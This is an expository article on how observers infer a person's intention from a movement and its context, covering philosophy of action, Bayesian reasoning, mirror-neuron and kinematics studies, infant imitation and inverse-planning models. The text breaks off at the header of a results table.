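# Inferring intended actions from observed behaviour when context changes their meaning

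## One movement, several possible actions

Inferring intention from behaviour means watching what someone does to work out what they are trying to achieve. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. Engineers want robots to do it too, so that they could learn a household task by watching a person carry it out. But the same movement can belong to quite different actions. Someone who reaches across a tea table and grasps a cup may be about to drink, or may have finished and be clearing the table, and the hand may look the same in both cases as it closes on the cup.

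In a 2005 brain-imaging study, *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues showed volunteers a hand grasping a cup at a table set for tea and at a table after tea. They reserved the word "intention" for the "why" of an action. That usage is worth adopting, along with some related distinctions. A movement is what the body physically does, described without any purpose, such as extending an arm or tightening the fingers around a cup. An action is a movement described by what the agent does in making it, such as drinking or clearing the table. A goal is an end state that the behaviour is directed towards. It may be immediate, such as having the hand on the cup, or later, such as having the cup at the lips or in the sink. The intention is what the agent means to bring about by acting. People can share a goal but differ in intention,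 as when two guests carry their cups to the same sink, one to help the host and the other to hide a chip in the rim. Context covers all the facts beyond the movement that bear on its meaning, from the crumbs on the plates to the rules of the house.

### Action under a description

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where the answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off the table because they were startled by a face in the window can name the cause of the movement, but not a reason for it. The question also doesn't apply when the agent replies, "I didn't know I was doing that."

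That reply is possible because a single action has many true descriptions, and the agent may know only some of them. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, reprints her example of a man sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a lot of sawdust. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

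In Anscombe's best-known case, a man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house lead a state that is exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner has told the man about the poison and about his hope that better men will take power. As the man's arm moves up and down, its shadow falls on a rockery, where from one spot it looks like a face, and the pump clicks out a noticeable rhythm. To test whether his action is intentional under each description, we can ask him "Why?" He can answer "Why are you pumping?" and "Why are you poisoning them?" But if he has never noticed the clicks, he has no answer to "Why are you beating out that rhythm?", and his action is not intentional under that description.

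The descriptions that pass the test also form a sequence, in which each one gives the intention behind the one before. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the household. A guest at the tea table might close her fingers to lift the cup, lift it to clear the table, and clear the table so that she can go home. An observer can infer one of these intentions correctly and still miss the next.

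Anscombe then varied the story so that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. In her view, this answer does not make the poisoning intentional. Two men could therefore pump with the same knowledge and the same arm movement, and only one of them would intend to kill. She also asked whether a man can settle what his intentions are merely by saying what they are, which is a fair worry about anyone who offers this excuse.

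Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who did most to spread the idea, used a more domestic example. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. *Intention*, Ferrero's chapter on Davidson, explains that an action is intentional under the descriptions that come from the desire and belief behind it. Here, the person wants a lit room and believes that flipping this switch will light it. Neither attitude involves a prowler, so the person alerts the prowler unintentionally. Ferrero adds a harder case, in which an electrician flips the switch only to test the circuit, knowing that the room will light up but not caring whether it does. Davidson's account doesn't settle whether she lights the room intentionally, because she foresees that effect but isn't aiming for it.

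Davidson also held that the desire and belief must cause the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. He also wants a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but only the first caused it. An observer with a complete list of Larry's wants and beliefs would still not know which of them he acted on. The same problem could arise with a guest who is thirsty and also keen to see the table cleared.

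Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional refers to any extra feature the action has at the time. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, reads her argument as aimed at physical features internal to the agent, which could be present whether or not the description "pumping water" or "waving" was true. He doubts that the argument rules out other features, because an intention that causes the movement might itself be the extra feature. The two disagree about what intentions are, but on either account an observer could not identify the intention from the arm's trajectory alone.

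### One act or several?

Anscombe and Davidson held that the man at the pump performs one action with many descriptions. In Davidson's view, we only ever move our bodies, and "the rest is up to nature." Alvin Goldman defended the opposite view in *Action and Crime*, a 1994 law-review article, having first put it forward in 1970. He held that moving the arm, pumping the water and poisoning the household are distinct though intimately related acts.

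His main argument relies on the principle that if two things are really one, whatever is true of the first is true of the second. Ned plays the piano, which sends Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. Ned's playing woke Molly, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly, since Dolly's nap didn't affect her. So the playing and the putting to sleep differ in at least one property and cannot be the same act. The argument also applies to the causes of acts. John, tense after a quarrel with his wife, answers the phone with a very loud "hello." His tension helps to explain his saying it loudly but not his saying it, because he would have said it anyway.

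Anscombe thought this way of counting was like treating the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* as two men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection: a man who pumps water at noon while smiling would seem to have done three pumpings. Goldman's partial answer is that if John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, there is exactly one instance of kissing, one of kissing tenderly and one of kissing on the cheek. John therefore kisses her only once, but he still performs several acts.

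The one-act view also has a problem. The man moved his hands before he poisoned anybody, so if the moving is the poisoning, it seems to have happened before itself. Defenders of the view can reply that saying this is merely odd, like saying that a man married his widow. Ordinary judgement may not settle the dispute, because Joseph Ulatowski found experimentally that people distinguish between actions differently depending on whether the outcome is morally good or bad.

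Whether the guest performs one act or several matters less to an observer than one might expect. She must find either the description under which the guest's act is intentional, on the one-act view, or which of the guest's acts is the intentional one, on Goldman's view. In both cases she could record the path of the hand to the millimetre and still not know whether to label it "drinking" or "clearing the table". The label also affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. If it records "moved the hand forty centimetres to the left", it will miss the cup the next time the cup is somewhere else.

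### How context fixes an action

Anscombe held that, in the right circumstances, moving an arm amounts to pumping, and pumping amounts to poisoning. Speaks's objection that it is hard to know what counts as part of the circumstances is reasonable. They include at least six kinds of fact.

A movement can count as a second action because of its physical effects. If a cup is holding down a pile of napkins beside an open window, a guest who lifts the cup also scatters the napkins. Goldman calls this relation causal generation, in which the effect of one act makes it true that the agent has also done a second thing. The second act need not be intentional. The University of Notre Dame seminar handout *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) gives the example of someone who sets the house on fire by flipping a switch.

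An agent's beliefs limit the descriptions under which an action can be intentional. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oedipus intentionally strikes a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strikes his father. Similarly, a guest who mistakenly thinks there is tea left in her cup reaches for it to drink. An observer who sees that the cup is empty, and assumes that the guest sees this too, will wrongly conclude that she is clearing up.

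Observers can easily overlook the other actions available to an agent because the agent didn't take them. If a guest takes the only cup on the table, an observer learns little about the guest's intention. But if the guest reaches past a full cup for a dirty one farther away, the guest probably doesn't intend to drink.

Conventions can make a movement count as an action that its physical properties alone would not make it. John Searle's formula for this is "X counts as Y in C". For example, sliding a piece of carved wood can count as checkmate in a game of chess. In an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, which Clifford Geertz made famous in *Thick Description*, two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. The movements are identical, so video would not show which boy was winking. As Geertz reports Ryle's point, winking is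 a single act, which consists of contracting the eyelid on purpose where a public code makes that a signal. The convention may not be enough without the right intention. The University of Notre Dame handout observes that a wave normally counts as a greeting, but perhaps not when the person waving wants to distract someone or make fun of how they wave. Similarly, where turning a cup over counts as refusing more tea, a guest who does so only to look for the maker's mark has not refused.

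Norms are shared standards that make an action required, permitted or forbidden in given circumstances. Carrying a cup to the counter is doing one's part in a café where customers clear their own tables, but the same movement is a favour in a café with waiters. Norms also affect how much praise or blame the agent deserves.

An audience can also change the action. A host who collects the cups after everyone has left is tidying, but if he collects them at midnight in front of guests who show no sign of leaving, he is probably hinting that they should go. Ryle's winker depends on an audience too, since he is signalling to one person and means the rest of the company not to notice.

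Some of these facts help determine what the action is. Without a code, for example, there is no wink to detect. Others only make one interpretation more likely. Crumbs and dregs suggest that someone grasping a cup is clearing the table, but a guest might also pick up a cup to drink cold tea among dirty plates. A fact can also do both. The café's rule makes returning the cup a way of doing one's share, and it gives an onlooker reason to expect customers to do it.

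### Bayes' rule and the cup

Bayes' rule puts numbers on the betting. It states how strongly an observer should believe in each possible intention after seeing a movement in a given context:

P(intention | movement, context) is proportional to P(movement | intention, context) × P(intention | context)

The vertical bar means "given." The last term, the prior, is the probability of the intention in this setting before the hand moves. The term in front of it, the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that intention would make this movement in this setting. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate intention, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to one.

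Suppose, with invented figures, that drinking and clearing are the only candidates and that the observer starts at 50% for each. She sees a hand grasp the cup. If drinkers and clearers are equally likely to make that grasp, she multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Once rescaled to sum to 100%, they are still 50% each, so she has learned nothing about the intention despite seeing the whole movement.

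If she can also see the empty plates and cold teapot on the rest of the table, and 90% of people who reach for a cup in scenes like this are clearing up, she can be 90% confident that this person is clearing up. The grasp is still uninformative, so her confidence comes from the scene.

Then she notices that the fingers are on the handle. Suppose 60% of drinkers take a cup that way but only 30% of clearers, who more often grab the body. The product for clearing is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and for drinking it is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the probability of clearing is 0.27 / 0.33, or about 82%. The grip is twice as likely under drinking, but it lowers her estimate for clearing by only eight percentage points because the scene favoured clearing by nine to one. The grip would have to be nine times as likely under drinking to bring her back to even odds.

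In this calculation, context affects both the prior and how informative the movement is. If the cup's handle faces the wall, people who intend to drink and people who intend to clear the cup away may all take it by the body, and the grip would then no longer distinguish them. The rule also divides belief only among the intentions the observer has considered. If the observer considers only "drink" and "clear", the calculation cannot identify a guest who is taking the cup to the kitchen for a refill.

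In computational work, the likelihoods usually come from a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A state is a description of the situation, and "action" loosely includes mere movements, such as a choice of grip. For example, a drinker's policy might include taking the cup's handle 60% of the time when it is in reach. A reward function assigns a number to states or actions to represent what the agent wants. One might give a point for tea drunk, and another a point for each cup cleared from the table. Using either function to model a guest doesn't imply that the guest is counting points. If there is only one cup on the table, an agent maximising either function would start by taking hold of it.

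## What people read from the movement and from the scene

*The motor theory of social cognition* (2005), by the philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, argues against the idea that people discover an agent's intention by rehearsing the agent's movement in their own motor system, the parts of the brain that control movement. In their version of the Jekyll and Hyde story, the same man is both Dr Jekyll, a renowned surgeon who removes the appendixes of patients under anaesthetic, and Mr Hyde, a sadist who makes exactly the same hand movements on people who are paralysed but awake, because he enjoys their pain. An observer who perfectly rehearsed the man's grasp of the scalpel still wouldn't know whether he meant to cure or to hurt.

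Jacob (2008), in *What do mirror neurons contribute to human social cognition?*, describes a sequence of intentions much like Anscombe's. A motor intention, such as pressing a switch, serves a prior intention, which comes from the agent's beliefs and desires. The same press serves the intention to turn the light on if the room is dark, and to turn it off if the room is lit. If one motor intention can serve many prior intentions, movements don't map one-to-one onto intentions, so an observer can't infer the prior intention from the movement alone.

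Jacob and Jeannerod stipulated that the two grasps were identical, so their case shows that one movement could serve two intentions, but not how often this happens. Someone who means to hurt might hold a scalpel slightly differently from someone who means to heal. Psychologists have since measured how much information about intention there is in kinematics, the measurable course of a movement, and how much of that information observers pick up.

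### Mirror neurons at the tea table

Jacob and Jeannerod were responding to excitement about mirror neurons, brain cells first found in macaque monkeys that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. Some researchers proposed that monkeys and people understand an action by matching it to their own motor commands for the same action. The tea-table study by Iacoboni and colleagues tested whether human brain areas with this mirror property respond only to what a person is doing or also to why the person is doing it.

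The researchers scanned 23 volunteers with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen linked to brain activity. The volunteers watched three kinds of 24-second clip. "Context" clips showed the tea things without a hand, arranged as if before or after tea. "Action" clips showed a hand grasping a cup against an empty background. "Intention" clips showed the hand grasping the cup in one of the two scenes. In both scenes, the hand took the cup by the handle as often as by the body, depending on which way the handle faced, so the grip did not reveal the intention. Eleven volunteers just watched, while the other twelve were told to work out why the hand was grasping the cup. Afterwards, volunteers in both groups associated the grasp with drinking in the first scene and with cleaning up in the second.

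An area in the right inferior frontal cortex responded more strongly to the Intention clips than to the other two kinds. It also responded more strongly to grasping-to-drink than to grasping-to-clean (p < 0.003), although its responses to the two scenes without a hand did not reliably differ. Iacoboni and colleagues concluded that this area codes intentions. They suggested that seeing a grasp in a familiar setting activates some cells for the grasp and others for the act that usually comes next, such as bringing the cup to the mouth. They thought the response to drinking was stronger because drinking is a more basic and practised action than cleaning.

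Jacob objected that a viewer might see the full teapot, conclude that the person is going to drink, and only then activate the motor commands for drinking. The scans cannot rule this out, since they show only that the activity accompanies a scene suggesting an intention. The scanner took one image of the brain every four seconds, too slow to show whether the viewer's interpretation or the motor activity came first. Jacob also noted that the volunteers could identify cleaning as easily as drinking, even though the area responded less to cleaning. He took this as a sign that the area contributes little to identifying intentions.

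The psychologist Gergely Csibra reached a similar conclusion in *Action mirroring and action understanding* (2007). He pointed out that the researchers had matched the grasps so that nothing in them distinguished drinking from cleaning. A brain therefore could not have inferred either intention from a copy of the grasp alone. Csibra proposed that observers first interpret an action using what they see, including the context, and that their motor system then reconstructs a movement that would achieve the goal. In his account, this reconstruction helps them anticipate what the agent will do next.

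Some experiments on monkeys support this account. In one, mirror neurons fired when a hand reached behind a screen where the monkey knew there was food, but not when the monkey knew there was nothing there, although the visible movement was the same. In another, over two months, monkeys watched people pick up food with sticks. Some cells that were active when the monkeys grasped food by hand began to respond to the sight of the stick, although the monkeys had never learned to use one. The monkeys could have recognised the goal of the movement, but they could not have been copying it, because they were unable to make it.

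The cognitive scientist Gregory Hickok rejected the theory more broadly. In *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (2009), he argued that no evidence from monkeys directly tested it and that the human evidence counted strongly against it. More recent claims by some supporters are closer to Csibra's position. In *Reading out bodily cues to predict interactions* (2025), Arcuri, Ardizzi and Gallese connect activity in these areas with predicting what an agent will do next. Vittorio Gallese was among the discoverers of mirror neurons.

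There is also evidence that one part of this network helps people use kinematics. *Kinematic priming of action predictions* (Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's earlier finding that temporarily disrupting the front of the inferior parietal lobule made people worse at reading intentions from movements. This region lies towards the back of the brain, and researchers have found mirror neurons in the corresponding part of the monkey brain. Disrupting the front of the inferior frontal gyrus did not have the same effect. The finding doesn't answer Jacob's and Csibra's objections to the tea-table study, though, because the grasps in that study contained no information about the intention.

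### How much of an intention shows in the hand

Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015), in *Intentions in the brain*, replied to the Jekyll and Hyde argument. They imagined Dr Watson watching the man pick up the scalpel, and proposed that Watson could tell Jekyll from Hyde by the reach and grasp alone. They based this on evidence that people shape a grasp to suit what they will do afterwards. In one experiment, people reached for a bottle to pour from it, move it, throw it or pass it to someone. Those who were about to pour extended their middle and ring fingers more than the others did. In another, people placed their thumb and index finger higher on a bottle when they were going to pour from it than when they were going to lift it.

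The grasps in these examples differ for a practical reason, since tilting a bottle calls for a different hold from lifting it. Jekyll and Hyde make the same incision, so they don't have that reason to grasp the scalpel differently. Hyde's excitement might still affect his grasp, but the experiments that Ansuini and colleagues reviewed did not compare healing with hurting. The evidence suggests that a grasp can be informative about what will follow, but it doesn't settle whether Watson could identify Hyde.

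Even if intentions alter the hand's movement, observers may not notice. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016), Cavallo, Koul and colleagues therefore measured the movements and tested the observers separately. They filmed 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to pour water into a small glass or to drink from the bottle, and used motion-capture cameras to record features such as wrist height and the gap between finger and thumb. From these measurements, a statistical classifier correctly identified the intention behind 92.3% of movements left out of its training.

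Cavallo and colleagues then showed new volunteers clips of the reaches, stopping each one when the fingers touched the bottle. The volunteers chose between "pour" and "drink" and rated their confidence. The researchers scored the responses by the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the probability that an observer would rate a random pouring clip as more pouring-like than a random drinking clip. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

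In the first experiment, observers watched the 100 reaches that were most typical of the intention behind them, and their average AUC was 0.608. A second group watched 256 reaches, including untypical ones, and scored 0.531, which was not reliably better than guessing. For a third group, the researchers used a model of the first group's choices to select 100 new clips that people should find easy to read. This group answered 67.7% correctly. Some reaches are evidently much easier to read than others, and the same people might score well or close to chance depending on which clips they see.

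The gap between the classifier and the observers may also help explain why earlier studies disagreed. In 2013, Naish and colleagues found that people could distinguish eating from placing only if they saw some of what happened after the grasp. Ansuini and colleagues objected that no one had checked whether those grasps differed before contact, so there may have been no earlier difference for the observers to detect.

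Scaliti and colleagues also distinguished the information a movement encodes from the information each observer reads. They showed 20 people a reach for a bottle, followed by a photograph of a man drinking or pouring. The participants only had to say what the man was doing, and they answered faster when the reach had the same intention as the action shown. An hour later, they watched the reaches again and judged the intention behind each one. The researchers used these judgements to model which features each person relied on.

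The reaches encoded enough information for a classifier to sort them perfectly, mainly using the height of the wrist, its sideways path and the angle of the back of the hand. Most observers used wrist height, fewer used the wrist's path, and only a few used the angle of the hand. The speed-up in the first task depended on how much information a person had read from a reach, not on how much the reach encoded. Participants' eye movements showed a similar effect. After a reach they read as pouring, they were more likely to look first at the part of the photograph where the bottle would meet the glass.

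This is better evidence that people use kinematics spontaneously than a task that asks them to guess the intention. But the reach and the photograph matched in three-quarters of the trials, so participants may have learned during the experiment which kind of reach usually came before which photograph.

An observer can also notice a difference between two movements and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Arcuri and colleagues filmed people grasping a wooden block, either to place it on a cylinder or to pass it to someone across the table. Forty observers saw only the arm, up to the moment of grasping, and guessed which action would follow. Their average AUC was 0.54, slightly above the chance level of 0.5. Twenty scored above 0.55, which the researchers classed as good decoding, and 13 were close to chance. The remaining seven scored below 0.45, so they tended to mistake each action for the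 other. Because the cut-offs are so close to 0.5, luck may have put some observers in the wrong group.

Those seven seem to have noticed the speed of the movements but misinterpreted it. In the clips, people who were about to pass the block moved more slowly and opened their hands less widely. The seven took fast, wide movements as signs of passing, so they had the likelihoods in Bayes' rule reversed. Like the good decoders, they correctly associated a low grip on the block with passing. Arcuri and colleagues suggest that people grip an object low to leave room for the other person's hand.

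The slower movements may have reflected the presence of a partner rather than an intention to pass. The researchers filmed the placing clips with the person alone at the table, whereas passing required a partner. In a further set of recordings, people also tended to slow down when they placed the block in front of a partner, although this difference was not significant after statistical correction. Some of the good decoders may therefore have been detecting that someone else was present. Because people move differently depending on who is with them, movement and context are harder to separate than the experiments' labels suggest.

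Arcuri and colleagues expected observers to do better if they could also see the person's face. A new group looked at the face more than at the hand or arm, but their average AUC was again 0.54. However, no one in this group was systematically wrong. The people in the clips had not used their gaze or head movements to signal what they were about to do, so the result doesn't show that faces are unhelpful in ordinary life.

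### When the scene and the movement disagree

The tea-table study gave viewers informative scenes with uninformative grasps, and the bottle studies did the opposite. Ravizzotti, Finisguerra and colleagues (2025), in *Age-related differences in the weighting of kinematic and contextual information*, varied both. Their clips showed a hand reaching towards a doughnut on a plate or cream puffs in a bowl, either to eat the food or to move its container. The table also held either a full cup and a closed teapot, suggesting that the meal was still to come, or an empty cup, an empty teapot and a used teabag, suggesting that it was over. The scene could therefore fit the movement or conflict with it.

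The researchers stopped each clip either soon after the hand set off or when it had nearly arrived. They measured how well 57 adults distinguished the two intentions using d′, a score that corrects for a general preference for one answer. A score of zero means the person cannot tell the intentions apart. When the clips stopped early, participants scored 1.36 if the scene fitted the movement and 0.79 if it conflicted. When the clips stopped late, the scores were 2.62 and 2.57, and the difference was no longer reliable.

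That is roughly what Bayes' rule would predict, since expectations from the scene should matter less as the movement becomes clearer. In this experiment, the movements became very clear. Eating the doughnut, for example, required a whole-hand grip, while moving its plate required a pinch, and the hand moved toward a different target in each case. With the subtler differences that Cavallo and colleagues studied, the scene might have mattered until the hand reached the object.

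Participants used the scene even though it matched the movement in only half of the clips, which made it useless as a guide to the correct answers. They received no feedback. They seem to have brought expectations from their own breakfasts, which helped or misled them depending on the clip. They were also biased overall towards answering "eat", perhaps because eating is what people usually do with food. Outside the laboratory, relying on the scene would often be sensible, because people tend to clear the table after a meal.

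Older participants, aged 46 to 80, distinguished the intentions less well than younger ones when the clips stopped early (0.86 against 1.29). They also answered these clips about 54 milliseconds faster when the scene fitted the movement, whereas the younger participants showed no reliable difference in speed. Ravizzotti and colleagues suggest that older people rely more on context to compensate for reading movements less well. But the scene affected both groups' accuracy to a similar extent, so the evidence for compensation comes only from the response times, where the statistical result was marginal.

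All these observers watched recordings of people who could not react to them. Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, studied live opponents instead. They analysed 38 pairs of people, and each pair played 300 games of rock-paper-scissors in motion-capture suits. The context was the history of play, including which moves had recently won or lost.

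A classifier correctly predicted a player's throw from wrist movement 47.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. To estimate whether opponents used this information, Keck and colleagues checked how often the opponent chose the throw that would beat the classifier's prediction. This happened in 39.2% of games, and they call it "likely readout".

This measure is based on the players' choices, not on what they reported seeing. Suppose the classifier labels Anna's wrist movement as scissors, and Ben throws rock. The researchers would count this as likely readout even if Ben was looking at the floor and threw rock out of habit. Keck and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is indirect and suggest testing it by asking people to identify throws made by computer-controlled figures in virtual reality.

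Another reason for caution is that likely readout was more common in games that players lost than in games they won. Yet someone who always threw the move that beats the classifier's prediction would win whenever the prediction was right. If their choices were otherwise unrelated to the classifier's errors, they would win nearly half of all games and lose only about a quarter. Keck and colleagues suggest that movements may be ambiguous or deceptive in competition, so that players who rely on them do badly. It is also possible that the measure often picks up something other than reading the opponent's hand.

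The researchers compared movement with several models of how players use past games. A reinforcement-learning model, which favours throws that have worked before, was the most successful. In games with a winner where this model and the movement pointed to different throws, players won 60.6% of the time when their choice agreed with the model and 42.7% when it agreed with the movement. This suggests that learning from results was more useful than following the opponent's wrist movements. But the researchers inferred the use of both movement and context from players' choices, so a player might match the model by repeating successful throws without thinking about the opponent's intentions. Rock-paper-scissors also gives players a reason to hide what they are about to do, which people rarely have when reaching for a teacup.

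### From two choices to open-ended life

Laboratory tasks are good for isolating a cue. If observers see only a reaching arm, in a clip that stops at the grasp, and can still reliably tell what the person intends to do, they must be using the movement. If people interpret the same reach differently in two scenes, the difference must come from the scene. The percentages these tasks produce are much harder to apply to everyday life, because they depend on which clips the researchers selected and which answers they allowed.

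Observers asked to choose between "drink" and "pour" don't have to think of either possibility themselves, and could sort the clips by wrist height without thinking about intentions. At a real table, someone may be reaching for the bottle to pass it on, read the label or move it away from a child, and several of these reaches might involve the same wrist height. Scaliti and colleagues took their clips from a larger collection that also included people passing the bottle and putting it in a box, but they tested only drinking and pouring. They expect that observers could manage three or four options, and that with more, observers might use context to narrow the list and kinematics to choose from what remains. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

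Most of these tasks also test only whether observers can tell what the person will do next, not why. Someone pouring water for a guest may use the same grasp whether they are being kind or hoping the guest will sober up. To distinguish these motives, an observer may need to know what has already happened at the table.

Finally, experimenters usually make the possible intentions equally common, whereas in life some are very rare. Suppose that one in every thousand people who pick up a scalpel in an operating theatre is a Hyde, and that Watson can classify both Jekylls and Hydes from their grasp with 92.3% accuracy, which is what Cavallo and colleagues' classifier achieved with bottles. Only about 1.2% of the people he identified as Hydes would be Hydes, because Jekylls are so common that the ones he misclassified would far outnumber the real Hydes. He could judge the person's intention better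 by checking whether the patient is under anaesthetic.

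## Reasoning backwards from behaviour to a goal

The observer at the tea table had figures for how often drinkers and clearers take a cup by its handle. Real observers rarely have such figures and would struggle to collect them, because they would have to watch many drinkers and many clearers with the cup in every position. Inverse planning replaces these figures with the assumption that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals. An observer can then calculate what someone with each goal would probably do, even in a scene she has never seen.

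The observer starts by listing the goals the agent might have. For each goal, she works out how well each available action would serve it, and therefore how likely an agent with that goal would be to choose that action. Then she sees what the agent does and applies Bayes' rule, using these probabilities as the likelihoods.

To turn "how well" into "how likely", researchers often use the noisy-rational choice rule:

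P(a | s, goal) is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a; goal))

The letter a stands for an action and s for the agent's current state. Q is a score for how well taking that action now would serve the goal, allowing for what the agent would still have to do afterwards. The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive and ensures that a given difference between two actions' scores always produces the same ratio between their probabilities. To get probabilities, the observer divides each result by the total for all available actions, so an action's probability depends on what else the agent could have done.

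The number β (beta) represents how reliably the agent picks the best action. If β is zero, the agent is equally likely to take any action, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its goal. If β is very large, the agent almost always takes the highest-scoring action. Values in between allow for slips, distraction and anything else the scores leave out.

### The lamp and the forehead

In 1988, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult switching on a lamp by pressing it with the forehead. A week later, almost 70% of them tried it with their own foreheads, as Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) recount in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*. No infant who hadn't seen the demonstration did this.

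György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király wondered why the infants used their heads when using their hands would have been easier. They suspected that the infants had noticed that the adult could have used her hands, and had concluded that using the head must have some advantage. In 2002, they reported a new version of the experiment. One group saw the adult with a blanket loosely around her shoulders and her hands free on the table. Another group saw her pretend to be cold and hold the blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the first group copied the head touch, but only 21% of the second. All the infants also used their hands.

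Inverse planning can reproduce the reasoning that Gergely and his colleagues attributed to the infants. Suppose the adult wants either to turn on the light by the easiest method or to use her head in particular, and the second goal has a prior of 20%. Suppose also that β is 1, and that using the hand scores two points more than using the head if she only wants light, but two points less if she wants to use her head.

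When her hands are free, a two-point lead makes the better method about 7.4 times as likely as the other, because exp(2) is about 7.4. Someone who wants to use her head does so 88% of the time, while someone who only wants light uses her head 12% of the time. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176 for wanting to use her head and 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096 for only wanting light. The probability that she wants to use her head is therefore 0.176 / (0.176 + 0.096), or about 65%.

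When her hands are holding the blanket, a head touch is the only method available. She will use it whichever goal she has, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability stays at 20%. The two cases differ only in whether her hands are free.

These results are close to the infants' 69% and 21%, but the prior and the two-point lead are invented. The hands-free figure would be about 40% with β at 0.5 and about 93% with β at 2. The percentages also measure different things, since the calculation gives one observer's confidence about the adult's goal and the experiment gives the share of infants who copied her. An infant could be sure that the adult preferred to use her head and still not want to try it.

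### Did the infants reason this way?

Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, argued that one-year-olds lack the abilities this reasoning requires. They would have to know what the adult could do with her hands, relate her body to their own, and imagine an action she did not take. In an earlier study by Paulus and Moore, children aged two and a half had difficulty choosing the right person to help with a task, such as a tall person instead of a short one to reach a high cupboard. That makes sophisticated reasoning at 14 months less plausible, although choosing a helper may be harder than noticing that someone's hands are full.

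Paulus and colleagues, including Bekkering from the original study, proposed a simpler explanation called motor resonance. On this account, infants are more likely to copy a movement if it closely matches one they can make themselves. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they lean forward to touch the lamp. The adult with free hands had hers on the table too, but the adult holding the blanket did not.

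Their experiments supported this. As Heimann and colleagues describe, infants copied the head touch most often when the adult's hands were on the table, even if she was holding a ball in each hand. They copied it less when her hands were in the air or hung under a blanket fastened with a large button.

Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, objected to the button. It was meant to show that the adult's hands were free, but the infants couldn't see her hands and may not have known what a button on a blanket does. In the calculation above, an observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the adult could have used her hands would be only about 30% confident that she wanted to use her head. Infants who reasoned rationally might therefore have copied her less too. But this objection doesn't explain the low rate of copying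 when the adult's hands were in the air, where the infants could see that they were empty.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggested that the blanket simply distracted the infants. They repeated the original experiment with an immediate test. 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when she was holding the blanket. For another group, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket five minutes earlier and played with the infant without using her hands, for example by kicking a ball. By the time she touched the lamp, the infants were used to the blanket, and 11 of 15 copied her.

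Neither of the other explanations easily accounts for this result. The adult's hands were occupied, so infants reasoning about her options should have copied her less. Her hands weren't on the table either, so motor resonance also predicts less copying. A defender of rational imitation might reply that someone who plays for five minutes without using her hands no longer seems cold, and that the infants may have thought she was choosing not to use them. Beisert and colleagues also tried to distract infants by putting red smiley faces on the table while the adult's hands were free. Only 8 of 15 copied her, but this rate did not differ significantly from either original group's.

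The original difference does not always appear. Heimann and colleagues tested 63 children, 30 in a laboratory and 33 at home or in day care. About half of the first group and 42% of the second copied the head touch, but whether the adult's hands were visible made no significant difference. In these experiments, the adult did not pretend to be cold, so the children had less reason to think she needed to hold the blanket. The laboratory group was also older, averaging nearly 17 months, and Gellén and Buttelmann (2019) report in *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life* that this selective copying becomes less common with age. But age can't explain the second group's result, because those children averaged about 13 months.

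### Aliens in a maze

Adults can say how likely they think each goal is, so researchers can compare their judgements directly with a calculation. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) did this in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They told 16 people that they would see aliens moving towards goals, then showed them a dot travelling across a grid with three possible destinations, A, B and C. A wall, either solid or with a gap, stood in the way. Each animation paused before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each destination was. The 99 animations varied the wall, the position of C and the alien's path.

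The models deducted one point for each step up, down or sideways and about 1.4 points for each diagonal step, so the best plan was the shortest route. They used the noisy-rational rule to calculate how likely the observed path was for each destination, then updated the probability of each destination with Bayes' rule.

The gap in the wall works much like the adult's free hands. If the wall is solid, an alien has to walk around it to reach either A or B, so the detour is weak evidence of which it wants. If the wall has a gap that gives a shorter route to B, an alien that walks around it is probably not heading for B. Participants drew this inference, rating A nearly twice as likely as B when an alien had ignored the gap and its latest steps fitted both equally well.

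Baker and colleagues compared three models of this kind with a rule of thumb based only on the alien's latest step. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw each path up to its last pause and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The table gives the average correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model assumes | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal |
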